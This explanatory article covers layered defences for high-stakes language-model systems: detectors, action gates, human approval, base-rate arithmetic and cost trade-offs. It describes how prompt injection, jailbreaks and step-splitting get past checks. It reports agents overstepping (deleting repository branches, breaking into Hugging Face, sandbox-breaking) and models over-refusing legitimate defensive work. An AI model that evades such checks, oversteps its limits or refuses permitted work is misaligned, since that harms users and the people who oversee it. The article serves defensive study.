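# Layered defences with human approval for high-stakes language-model systems: missed attacks against delay

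## What the checks are and what they defend against

Layered defence of a language-model system means putting several checks between a person's request and the system's response, so that an attack that gets past one check may still be stopped by another. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Connecting it to tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, makes it an agent, which can act as well as answer. Operators tend to build layers where a single mistake would do serious harm, such as around a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon, or an agent that can move money or change a company's servers. The last check is often a person, who must approve an action before it runs. Every check takes time and will sometimes stop legitimate work, which operators accept in return for a lower chance of missing an attack.

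Security engineers call this defence in depth. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug successive lines of trenches so that an enemy who broke through one would meet another. Operators of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford spoke of "lines of defense". The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have appeared there in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. The US Department of Defense (2000) made defence in depth its official strategy for protecting computer networks. An undated National Security Agency paper, also called *Defense in Depth*, argues that even the best products have weaknesses and an adversary will eventually find one, so a defender should use several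 mechanisms, each presenting a different obstacle and able to detect attacks as well as block them. The obstacles need to differ because two copies of the same check fail on the same attacks.

### One request through the pipeline

In a hypothetical example, an employee asks a payments assistant to pay the week's invoices. The assistant reads the mailbox, opens the invoices, looks up the suppliers and proposes transfers. An ordered set of checks, called a pipeline, covers this process. A full pipeline has six stages, the last of which takes place after the money has been sent.

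The request first goes through a detector, an automatic check that scores text, a model's internal activity or a proposed action for signs of attack. In the set-up that Shire and Kim tested in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the detector receives a single piece of text, keeps no memory of earlier ones, and either blocks the text or passes it on. Such a check comes early and can take little compute, but it has no access to anything that happens afterwards. An agent also takes in more text as it works, and that text needs its own detector. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. A probe scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. If the content looks like an attempted hijack, the probe adds a warning but still lets the text through. On the payments desk, this probe would scan the invoices.

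The next check is the model's own refusal. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the model has the conversation and the documents, which is more context than most outside filters get. But the attacker is targeting the same model, so a successful attack also disables the refusal. OpenAI's September 2026 account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release lists refusals as one layer alongside system-level classifiers and offline detection.

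A third check reads the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that first assesses the prompt and then reads the answer in small batches, always together with the prompt. Anthropic's previous system judged prompts and answers separately, so it missed harmful answers that look innocent without the prompt. In red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system), the combined classifier let through 2 serious attacks in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though the ratio is uncertain because it rests on only two attacks. This kind of check can stop an answer partway, but the user may already have read what was displayed before then.

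The payments assistant's transfers matter more than its words, so its pipeline needs a gate, a point that holds each action until a check allows it. In Claude Code, a fixed list of safe tools lets file reads pass because they change nothing, and edits inside the user's own project pass because the user can review and reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot sway the classifier towards a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile text. As a result, the classifier cannot trace details that came from tool results back to their source. A payments gate built the same way would have the employee's request and a proposed transfer of £4,000 to a certain account, but not the invoice that the account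 number came from.

Some actions then go to a person. Escalation means passing a case to a slower and more capable reviewer, human or machine. Claude Code escalates after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the process ends if nobody is there to ask. A human approver can see whatever the interface displays and can find out more, for example by phoning the supplier. In principle the approver can stop any action that has not yet run, but how often approvers catch bad actions has to be measured by experiment.

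In the last check, someone reviews the logs. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study a setup in which a detector scores the record of each finished session and sends suspicious ones to an analyst. They note that their detection rates count hijacks that the analyst finds afterwards, not actions that anyone prevented. Even after a late discovery, the firm may recover the money, and the case can help to tune the earlier checks.

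Checks at different stages cause different kinds of delay. The first is the wait for an answer. A check on the prompt can postpone the first word. A check that keeps pace with the writing adds little delay that the reader would notice, but if the operator withholds the answer until a check has read all of it, the reader sees nothing until the whole answer is finished. The second is the wait for an action to run. An action gate may delay an agent that takes fifty steps fifty times, and Anthropic exempted in-project edits partly to spare routine coding this delay. The third is the wait for a person, which depends on who is on duty and how long the queue is. Engineers can shorten the first two with faster software, but that doesn't make an approver available sooner. *Engineering trust*, a Help Net Security article by a security lead for Fitbit's health coach, reports that added latency often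 worries engineering teams and their managers, and recommends a small, fast model for the defensive layer.

### Attackers, and agents that overstep

In a jailbreak, the adversary is the user, who writes a prompt designed to get help that the model is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually honest, and the adversary is someone else who has planted instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or an invoice, to divert the model from the user's task. Shire and Kim also use "prompt injection" for hostile instructions that a user types directly, and Abbasi and colleagues call the planted kind "indirect". The distinction affects where the checks should go, because a detector that reads only an employee's request will miss an instruction hidden in an invoice.

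An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, one of which is prompt injection. The agent may also be overeager, understanding the task but going further than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, for instance about whether other people share a resource. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic reported at the time of the post that it had not seen this in practice. The company's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted changes to a production database.

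The same gate may catch all of these, since a transfer can be bad whatever led to it, but its error rates may differ among them. Anthropic's full gate missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could reasonably be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Neither set tests the gate against a determined human adversary, who can study it and adjust. Much of the published evidence on approving agents' actions concerns overeager agents and is not evidence about attackers.

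### Two errors and one threshold

A check can fail in two ways. A false negative lets an attack or a dangerous action through, while a false positive flags something legitimate. The false negative rate is the share of all attacks or dangerous actions that the check lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of all legitimate requests or actions that it flags. False positives can also do harm. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that safeguards which pause or end an agent's activity may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

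Most detectors give each item a score, and the check flags any item that scores at or above a threshold the operator picks. Here are ten invented payments, five honest and five hostile, with the result at each of three thresholds.

| Proposed payment | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to the usual landlord | honest | 0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
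| Monthly payroll | honest | 0.15 | pass | pass | pass |
| False invoice, ordinary amount | hostile | 0.30 | flag | pass | pass |
| Customer refund | honest | 0.35 | flag | pass | pass |
| First payment to a new supplier | honest | 0.45 | flag | pass | pass |
| False invoice, unknown payee | hostile | 0.55 | flag | flag | pass |
| Real invoice, altered account | hostile | 0.70 | flag | flag | pass |
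| Old supplier, genuinely new account | honest | 0.75 | flag | flag | pass |
| Large transfer, no invoice | hostile | 0.85 | flag | flag | flag |
| Whole balance to a stranger | hostile | 0.95 | flag | flag | flag |
| *False negatives* | | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| *False positives* | | | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest people. No threshold eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms, because an old supplier with a new bank account resembles a fraud. Telling them apart requires a better detector or more information.

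Real detectors can be harder to tune than the table suggests. Shire and Kim tested one of theirs on 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks. It scored 62.8% of them at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above, with very few in between. The wrongly flagged prompts scored as high as the detector's most confident detections, so a modest change to the threshold would not clear them. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false alarms than these stress tests, but the results show that an operator cannot count on eliminating false alarms by adjusting the threshold.

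### When attacks are rare

Half the payments in the table are hostile, far more than a firm would normally see. The share of all traffic that is hostile is called the base rate, and neither error rate depends on it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, notes that the false negative rate describes how a detector behaves on attacks, however many there are, whereas the operator's actual risk depends on the number of attacks. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack also depends on the base rate.

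Suppose the payments assistant proposes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are hostile, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of honest actions. It therefore catches 9 attacks and misses 1. It also flags 1% of 9,990 honest actions, which is about 100. The day's total is about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real, or 8%. That last figure, the share of alarms that are real, is the detector's precision:

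precision = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest actions can still raise mostly false alarms, because honest actions far outnumber attacks. Catching all ten attacks instead of nine would raise precision, the share of alarms that are real, only to 9%. If the detector still caught nine but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest actions, it would raise about 19 alarms, and nearly half would be real.

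Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the base-rate fallacy to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The fallacy is to ignore how rare a condition is when judging a positive test for it. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are hostile. If a detector catches every intrusion but also flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% are. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit what such a system can do, because a security officer who sees too many will learn to ignore the alarm.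 The traffic figures were assumptions, as Axelsson said, and the claim about the officer relied on studies of power stations and paper mills because there were no experiments on computer security at the time.

Studies of detectors for language models support this arithmetic. Shire and Kim calculate that a detector that had looked excellent on ordinary test data would have a precision of 89% with nine harmless inputs to each attack, but 7% with 999, the payments assistant's base rate. Abbasi and colleagues assumed a far higher attack rate, 2% of sessions, and one of their detectors still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. They also found that the kind of honest traffic matters about as much as the amount. That detector's precision was 11.7% when all the honest sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A payments desk that deals with new suppliers every day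 should expect its traffic to be closer to the second case.

Very low false positive rates are possible, at least in a narrow domain. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If the payments detector could match that 0.05% and still catch nine attacks in ten, it would raise five false alarms a day alongside nine correct ones. But those classifiers detect weapons-related content, which few ordinary conversations resemble, whereas fraudulent payments are designed to look like ordinary ones.

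How much precision an operator needs depends on what an alarm triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which uses nearly the same numbers for a defence against fraudulent calls, notes that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm triggers a callback before a high-value transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also recommends calculating precision over a range of base rates, since operators rarely know the true one. With the same detector, nearly half of the payments assistant's alarms would be real if there were 100 hostile actions a day instead of 10, but fewer than 1 in 100 would be real if there were only one.

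## When fewer missed attacks are worth the delay

Even if only one alarm in twelve is real, it can be worth having a person check each one when the payments are large enough. The decision depends on how much a missed attack would cost, how many attacks the extra check would stop, and how much it would inconvenience honest users.

### What makes an action high-stakes

An action or answer is high-stakes if a single mistake could cause a loss that is large for whoever bears it and that nobody can fully undo. How carefully an operator should check it also depends on whether the loss would fall on the operator or on someone else, and whether an attacker needs to get through only once to succeed.

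In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model grades flagged sessions from 0 to 10 on a single scale that combines the size of the harm with its reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file, which the user can reverse, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database (one in live use by a business) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. These examples suit coding, where the company that runs the agent usually bears the loss. They are less useful for judging harm to outsiders, as two of the four cases below show.

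| Case | Size of the loss | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it | Is one success enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer to a fraudster | the sum sent | sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | the firm, its bank or its insurer | yes |
| Deleted production database | from hours of work to the whole business | yes with a good backup, otherwise no | the firm and its customers | yes |
| Leaked patient file | often small in money, possibly severe for the patient | no | mostly the patient | yes |
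| Detailed help with a biological weapon | up to mass deaths | no | strangers | probably not, for a single answer |

A $100 transfer is not high-stakes for a firm, even if the money is never recovered, but a $100,000 transfer could ruin a small firm. The harm from deleting a database depends mainly on whether there is a backup. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security-training organisation) recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. If an agent deletes data that has such a backup, the firm loses the time it takes to restore it. An operator can therefore sometimes make an action less dangerous instead of paying someone to review it.

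The definition refers to whoever bears the loss because of cases like the patient file. A hospital that counted only its own fines and legal bills would spend too little on checking, because most of the harm falls on the patient, who has no say in the hospital's budget. No one can make a leaked diagnosis secret again, so a check that finds the leak afterwards does little for the patient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models as separate claims, and distinguishes asynchronous monitoring from measures that block.

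Help with a biological weapon easily meets the definition, but one successful answer may not be enough. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it worries less about a single response getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It calls this a hypothesis. If it holds, the attacker is much less likely to succeed. Suppose a check misses 5% of attempts. An attacker who needs one success and can keep trying has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting it within twenty attempts. An attacker who needs five successes in a row, and loses the account at the first failure, has about a 3 in 10 million chance (0.05⁵).

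Both calculations assume that each attempt is independent. This is no longer true once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, which works on many prohibited requests without redesign. The attacker might get all five answers with that one jailbreak. OpenAI treats universal jailbreaks as a particularly important threat and expects that some will always exist.

Computer attacks are harder to classify. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. One finished exploit might be enough for the first. But a user can also assemble an attack from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI prioritises attacks that people can reuse widely, and also tracks one-off failures that would enable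 an important step towards severe harm.

### The break-even rule

For one proposed action, let p be the chance that it is hostile, L the loss if a hostile action runs, and r the share of hostile actions that an extra reviewer would stop. The expected loss is p × L without the reviewer and p × (1 − r) × L with the reviewer, so adding the reviewer reduces the expected loss by p × r × L.

Against this the operator sets c, the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. There is also a cost when the reviewer refuses honest actions. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of them and each refusal costs B, this adds (1 − p) × f × B on average. Extra review pays when

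p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose review and delay cost $3 and the reviewer stops half of all attacks, leaving wrongful refusals aside for now. For a $100,000 loss, review pays once p exceeds 3 / (0.5 × 100,000), which is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. For a $100 loss, the threshold is 6%, or about 1 in 17. A firm that reviewed small and large payments at the same rate would either waste money on the small ones or take too much risk on the large ones.

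Now suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of honest payments and each refusal costs $200, counting phone calls and the annoyance to suppliers. That adds about $2 to the average cost of a review. The threshold rises to 0.01% for the $100,000 loss and to almost 10% for the $100 loss.

The same rule shows what a detector contributes. The payments assistant in the earlier example proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are hostile. With no detector, p is 0.1% for every payment, and a $3 review that stops half of all attacks is worth its cost for payments above $6,000. Among the 109 payments the detector flags, p is about 8%, so review is worth its cost above about $73. Among the rest, one payment in about 9,900 is hostile, so review is worth its cost only above roughly $59,000, and the reviewer can leave most medium-sized payments alone.

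These cut-offs are a little optimistic. Attacks that get past the detector are probably well disguised, so the reviewer may stop fewer than half of them. And p depends partly on what the operator does. If fraudsters learn that nobody reviews unflagged payments below $59,000, they will send payments of $58,000. The operator can make this harder by keeping the cut-off secret, reviewing some smaller payments at random, and adding up payments to the same account.

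The rule also works for agents that overstep their instructions, if p is the chance of a dangerous action from any cause and r comes from tests on such agents rather than on attackers.

### When the premises fail

The calculation above treats r as fixed, but reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of the bad cases as they review more cases. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers reviewing a coding agent's commands stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous ones early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. At 5%, the threshold for a $100,000 loss is 0.06%, ten times the threshold for a reviewer who stops half.

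Giving an approver another case can therefore do harm even if that case would be worth reviewing by itself. Suppose an approver reviews twenty $100,000 payments a day, each with a 0.1% chance of being an attack. The expected loss without review is $2,000 a day, so an approver who stops half of the attacks saves $1,000. The firm then adds 200 payments of $100 a day with the same chance of attack, and the busier approver stops only 40% of attacks. Reviewing the small payments saves $8 a day, but the saving on the large ones falls by $200. The firm would have done better to leave the small payments out, even if the additional reviews had cost nothing.

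L is a problem for a different reason: people may not agree on its dollar value. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If we again leave out wrongful refusals, review is worth its cost when L exceeds c / (p × r). If one request in ten million would lead to a biological attack, a $3 review that stops half of these attacks is worth its cost when the loss from an attack is above $60 million. People who disagree about how to value a life would still agree that a mass-casualty attack exceeds that. The patient file is less clear, because with a 0.1% chance of a leak, the same review is worth its cost only if keeping the file private is worth more than $6,000, and reasonable people could differ about that. A hospital may prefer to require a person's approval for every disclosure outside the building, so that no one has to put a price on a patient's privacy.

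Calling a loss priceless doesn't settle the matter either, because an infinite L would justify refusing every question about biology, including those from people developing vaccines, whose work also saves lives. But the chance of misuse isn't zero. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. How much a model can help is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card places its Mythos 5 model at CB-1, which concerns existing weapons, and below CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic says it is much less clear than for earlier models that Mythos 5 falls below CB-2, and thinks that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

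Finally, the $3 figure is based on the assumption that waiting does little harm, which may not be true in emergency medicine. If a hospital assistant proposes to call the stroke team and the call waits ten minutes for approval, the delay may harm the patient more than any mistaken call would harm the hospital. Requiring approval delays the call in every genuine emergency and helps only in the occasional case where the call is a mistake. A hospital could reasonably let the call go out at once and have someone cancel it if it was wrong.

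Defenders against computer attacks have a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have met high refusal rates from the leading models, because finding a flaw to fix it resembles finding one to exploit it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause defenders more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the blogger thezvi expressed surprise in *Claude Opus 5* that the company had apparently tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Hugging Face could have applied for an exemption through Anthropic's verification programme, but the middle of an attack is a bad time to apply.

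The AWS and SANS specialists also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person. They propose measuring how many minutes a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it, although an agent can act in milliseconds. Suspending the agent first makes sense when it is easy to restart and the damage it might do next is hard to repair. It makes less sense when patients or customers need what the agent is running at that moment.

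### What developers do with their strongest models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish a break-even calculation, but their decisions about the strongest models involve the same quantities. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. That delay affected the whole product and everyone waiting for it.

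After release, much of the added cost is computing. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it monitors all of Astra's external tool use for signs of the model overstepping, at "significant compute cost". The system card gives one exception, an older programming interface in which Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before it continues. Elsewhere, such as in the programming interface for developers, the task stops. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, so this monitor is not enough for irreversible actions.

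Other safeguards apply to the account and take effect over days or weeks. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. It can then add monitoring, apply a stricter refusal boundary, restrict the account's use for biology or cybersecurity, or ban it. These measures suit threats that require repeated help. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is imprecise and may affect people doing useful defensive work.

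A test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, gives some idea of the trade-off that OpenAI accepted. SecureBio gave Astra, with its safeguards on, one set of biology questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the first set, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the second set, up from 1%.

Suppose that 100,000 biology requests include ten that the model should refuse. At SecureBio's rates, Astra would stop 1.7 more of those ten than its predecessor did, but would also refuse about 3,700 more honest requests, or roughly 2,200 for each extra harmful request stopped. If each wrongful refusal costs a scientist $10 of time, the exchange is worthwhile only if stopping one more harmful request prevents at least $22,000 of expected harm. A 1 in 4.5 million chance of preventing a catastrophe costing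 $100 billion would be enough. The exchange could well be worthwhile, but that depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Ordinary scientists' questions may also be refused less often than these test questions were, which would strengthen the case for the stricter setting.

Anthropic has recently been moving in the other direction, towards blocking fewer requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks on that model by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either medicine or an attack. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further reduction in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with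 a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks hindered users without improving safety, and the company has improved its detectors instead of just moving a threshold. The figures on blocks aren't enough to confirm Anthropic's claim, because a weaker safeguard would also block less.

When Fable blocks a request, Anthropic also has an older model answer it, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. This lowers B, the rule's term for the harm of a wrongful refusal, so the operator can justify refusing more often. The fallback helps least when the user is a specialist who needs the strongest model.

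### Restricted access

Developers increasingly offer those specialists the same model with looser safeguards, but only after vetting them. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are one underlying model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic as saying that strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

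The break-even rule suggests why separate settings for vetted researchers and the public can help. Hostile requests should be rarer among vetted researchers, so each block prevents less expected harm. A wrongful refusal also hurts a researcher more, because the research depends on the answer. A single setting for everyone would be too strict for the researchers or too loose for the public.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed far more security tasks with the access offered to vetted security workers. OpenAI provides this access through its Daybreak programme, which has a tier called Blue for defensive work. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw is real) under ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Blue still has limits, and with it Astra fully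 completed only 3.5% of a separate test that included arbitrary cyber requests.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released on 30 October. Its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are the same as Astra's. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4% of questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra and 1.8% for the previous version, Rosalind 5.5.

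Vetting moves most of the delay to the start, so a laboratory waits once for approval and then works with fewer interruptions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a vetting process with several steps. OpenAI verifies the organisation and reviews its intended use, and a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms. The organisation then decides which of its members may use the model. Access has two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for frontier biology, and approval for Discovery doesn't carry over to Research. Customers may not give outsiders access through their own products.

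Access to the most capable security models is narrower. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced work such as penetration testing, and planned to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks. According to OpenAI, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Such a tool would be useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic also limits the risk by restricting what some customers can do with a model, rather than whether they can use it. Enterprise customers outside its verification programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer fixes them.

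Vetting has weaknesses too. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted account and approved users who go beyond their approved purpose, so individual members must turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. The people Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work were scientists, so professional standing alone can't establish that a user is safe. Vetting an organisation lowers p, but not to zero, and a hostile user inside a vetted organisation can do more because the model refuses less. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks their most dangerous requests.

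### When a person has to decide

The AWS and SANS specialists would send every high-impact action to a person, whatever the detector's confidence score, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. The break-even rule supports mandatory review, at least for very large losses. In the payments example, about one in 9,900 unflagged payments was still hostile. Reviewing a $100,000 payment is worth the $3 cost if the chance that it is hostile is at least 1 in 17,000, so review was worthwhile even for payments the detector had passed. Few operators have enough attacks to measure whether a detector's error rate is low enough to make that review unnecessary.

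Anthropic gives similar advice about Claude Code. Its automatic check is now the default for most individual and team subscribers, and the company reports that the check catches far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This recommendation is consistent with the reported result if the person reviews a few important actions in addition to the automatic check. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

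OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind-6 customers to have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. This protects against scientific mistakes and careless use. It would do little against a malicious customer, who would also choose the reviewer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the main legal duty in Europe, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

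The Act has no general requirement that a person approve each action in advance. It comes closest with some systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, subject to exceptions. For other high-risk systems, a provider could satisfy Article 14 with monitoring, alerts and a way to intervene, if these are effective in context. This flexibility matters for the triage of emergency patients, which the Act counts as high-risk, because requiring prior approval there could lead to deaths.

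The Act defines "high-risk" by a list of uses, which doesn't match the definition of high stakes given above. Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. It doesn't include an assistant that pays a company's invoices, however large, and it generally doesn't include a coding agent that can delete an ordinary firm's database. Help with biological weapons falls mainly under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. An operator that reviewed only what Article 14 covers could therefore leave a $100,000 transfer unchecked.

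The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the two delays at 16 and 12 months.

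An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, already lets people in many cases demand that a human reconsider a significant, fully automated decision about them, such as the refusal of a loan. Because this review comes after the decision, it can reverse a loan refusal but can't undo the leak of a file.

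## How layers combine, and when they fail together

In the break-even rule, r is the share of hostile actions that the extra reviewer would stop, counting only those that every earlier check has let through. A check that stops 90% of attacks when tested alone may stop a much smaller share of the attacks that get past the earlier checks.

The usual argument for layers has four premises:

1. Each layer misses some attacks.
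2. Different layers miss different attacks.
3. An attack must get past every layer to succeed.
4. Getting past one layer doesn't show the attacker how to get past the next.

If all four premises were true, a few mediocre checks would make a very strong defence. Hardly anyone disputes that every layer misses something. The other three are only partly true, and how true they are depends on which layers the operator picks.

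### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of honest requests, and either one can block a request. An attack then succeeds only if both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But an honest request must pass both detectors, so the false alarm rate nearly doubles to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

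If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two detectors that examine the same input:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two detectors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.5, both miss the same attack at a rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Adding the second detector therefore cuts misses by a little under half, whereas it would cut them to 1% if the misses were independent.

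The operator could instead block only what both detectors flag. A cascade often works this way, with a first check that uses little compute examining everything and a second that uses more examining only what the first flagged, which it can clear. An attack now gets through if either detector misses it, so misses rise and false alarms fall.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed, independent | Attacks missed, correlation 0.5 | Honest requests flagged, independent | Honest requests flagged, correlation 0.5 |
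|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either may block | 1% | 5.5% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The payments assistant from the earlier examples proposes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them hostile. Suppose the two detectors' errors are independent. If either detector can block an action, one attack gets through every ten days, but there are about 199 false alarms a day and fewer than 5% of alarms are real. If both must agree to block, there is about one false alarm a day, but about two attacks get through each day. Correlated errors make both arrangements perform more like a single detector, so an operator who required agreement to avoid false alarms would get about 50 a day instead of one.

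### A layer can miss nearly everything

Some layers add almost no protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023 and attacked them with automated searches. One safeguard, a filter for improbable wording, blocked all 100 prompts that carried a fixed nonsense suffix but none of 100 fluent ones. On one of the models, they also ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. Four of the seven blocked between 0 and 30 prompts each, while a separate guard model, trained to recognise harmful requests, blocked 786.

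Even the guard model's miss rate varied with the attacker's search method. It missed 3% of attacks from one search and 19% from another, although the second search tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. An operator who used 3% in the formula above would have been wrong by a factor of about six against the second attacker.

A detector's miss rate also depends on its threshold and the traffic it is tested on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors for prompt injection in the text that tools return to an agent. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged about a fifth of the harmless tool outputs. At a threshold that kept false alarms rare, a detector could miss almost every injection. Yet one of the detectors, PIGuard, caught nearly every injection in an older test set at the same false alarm rate. Multiplying two published miss rates is therefore unsafe unless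 both come from the same kind of traffic and from thresholds the operator would use.

### Do different layers miss different attacks?

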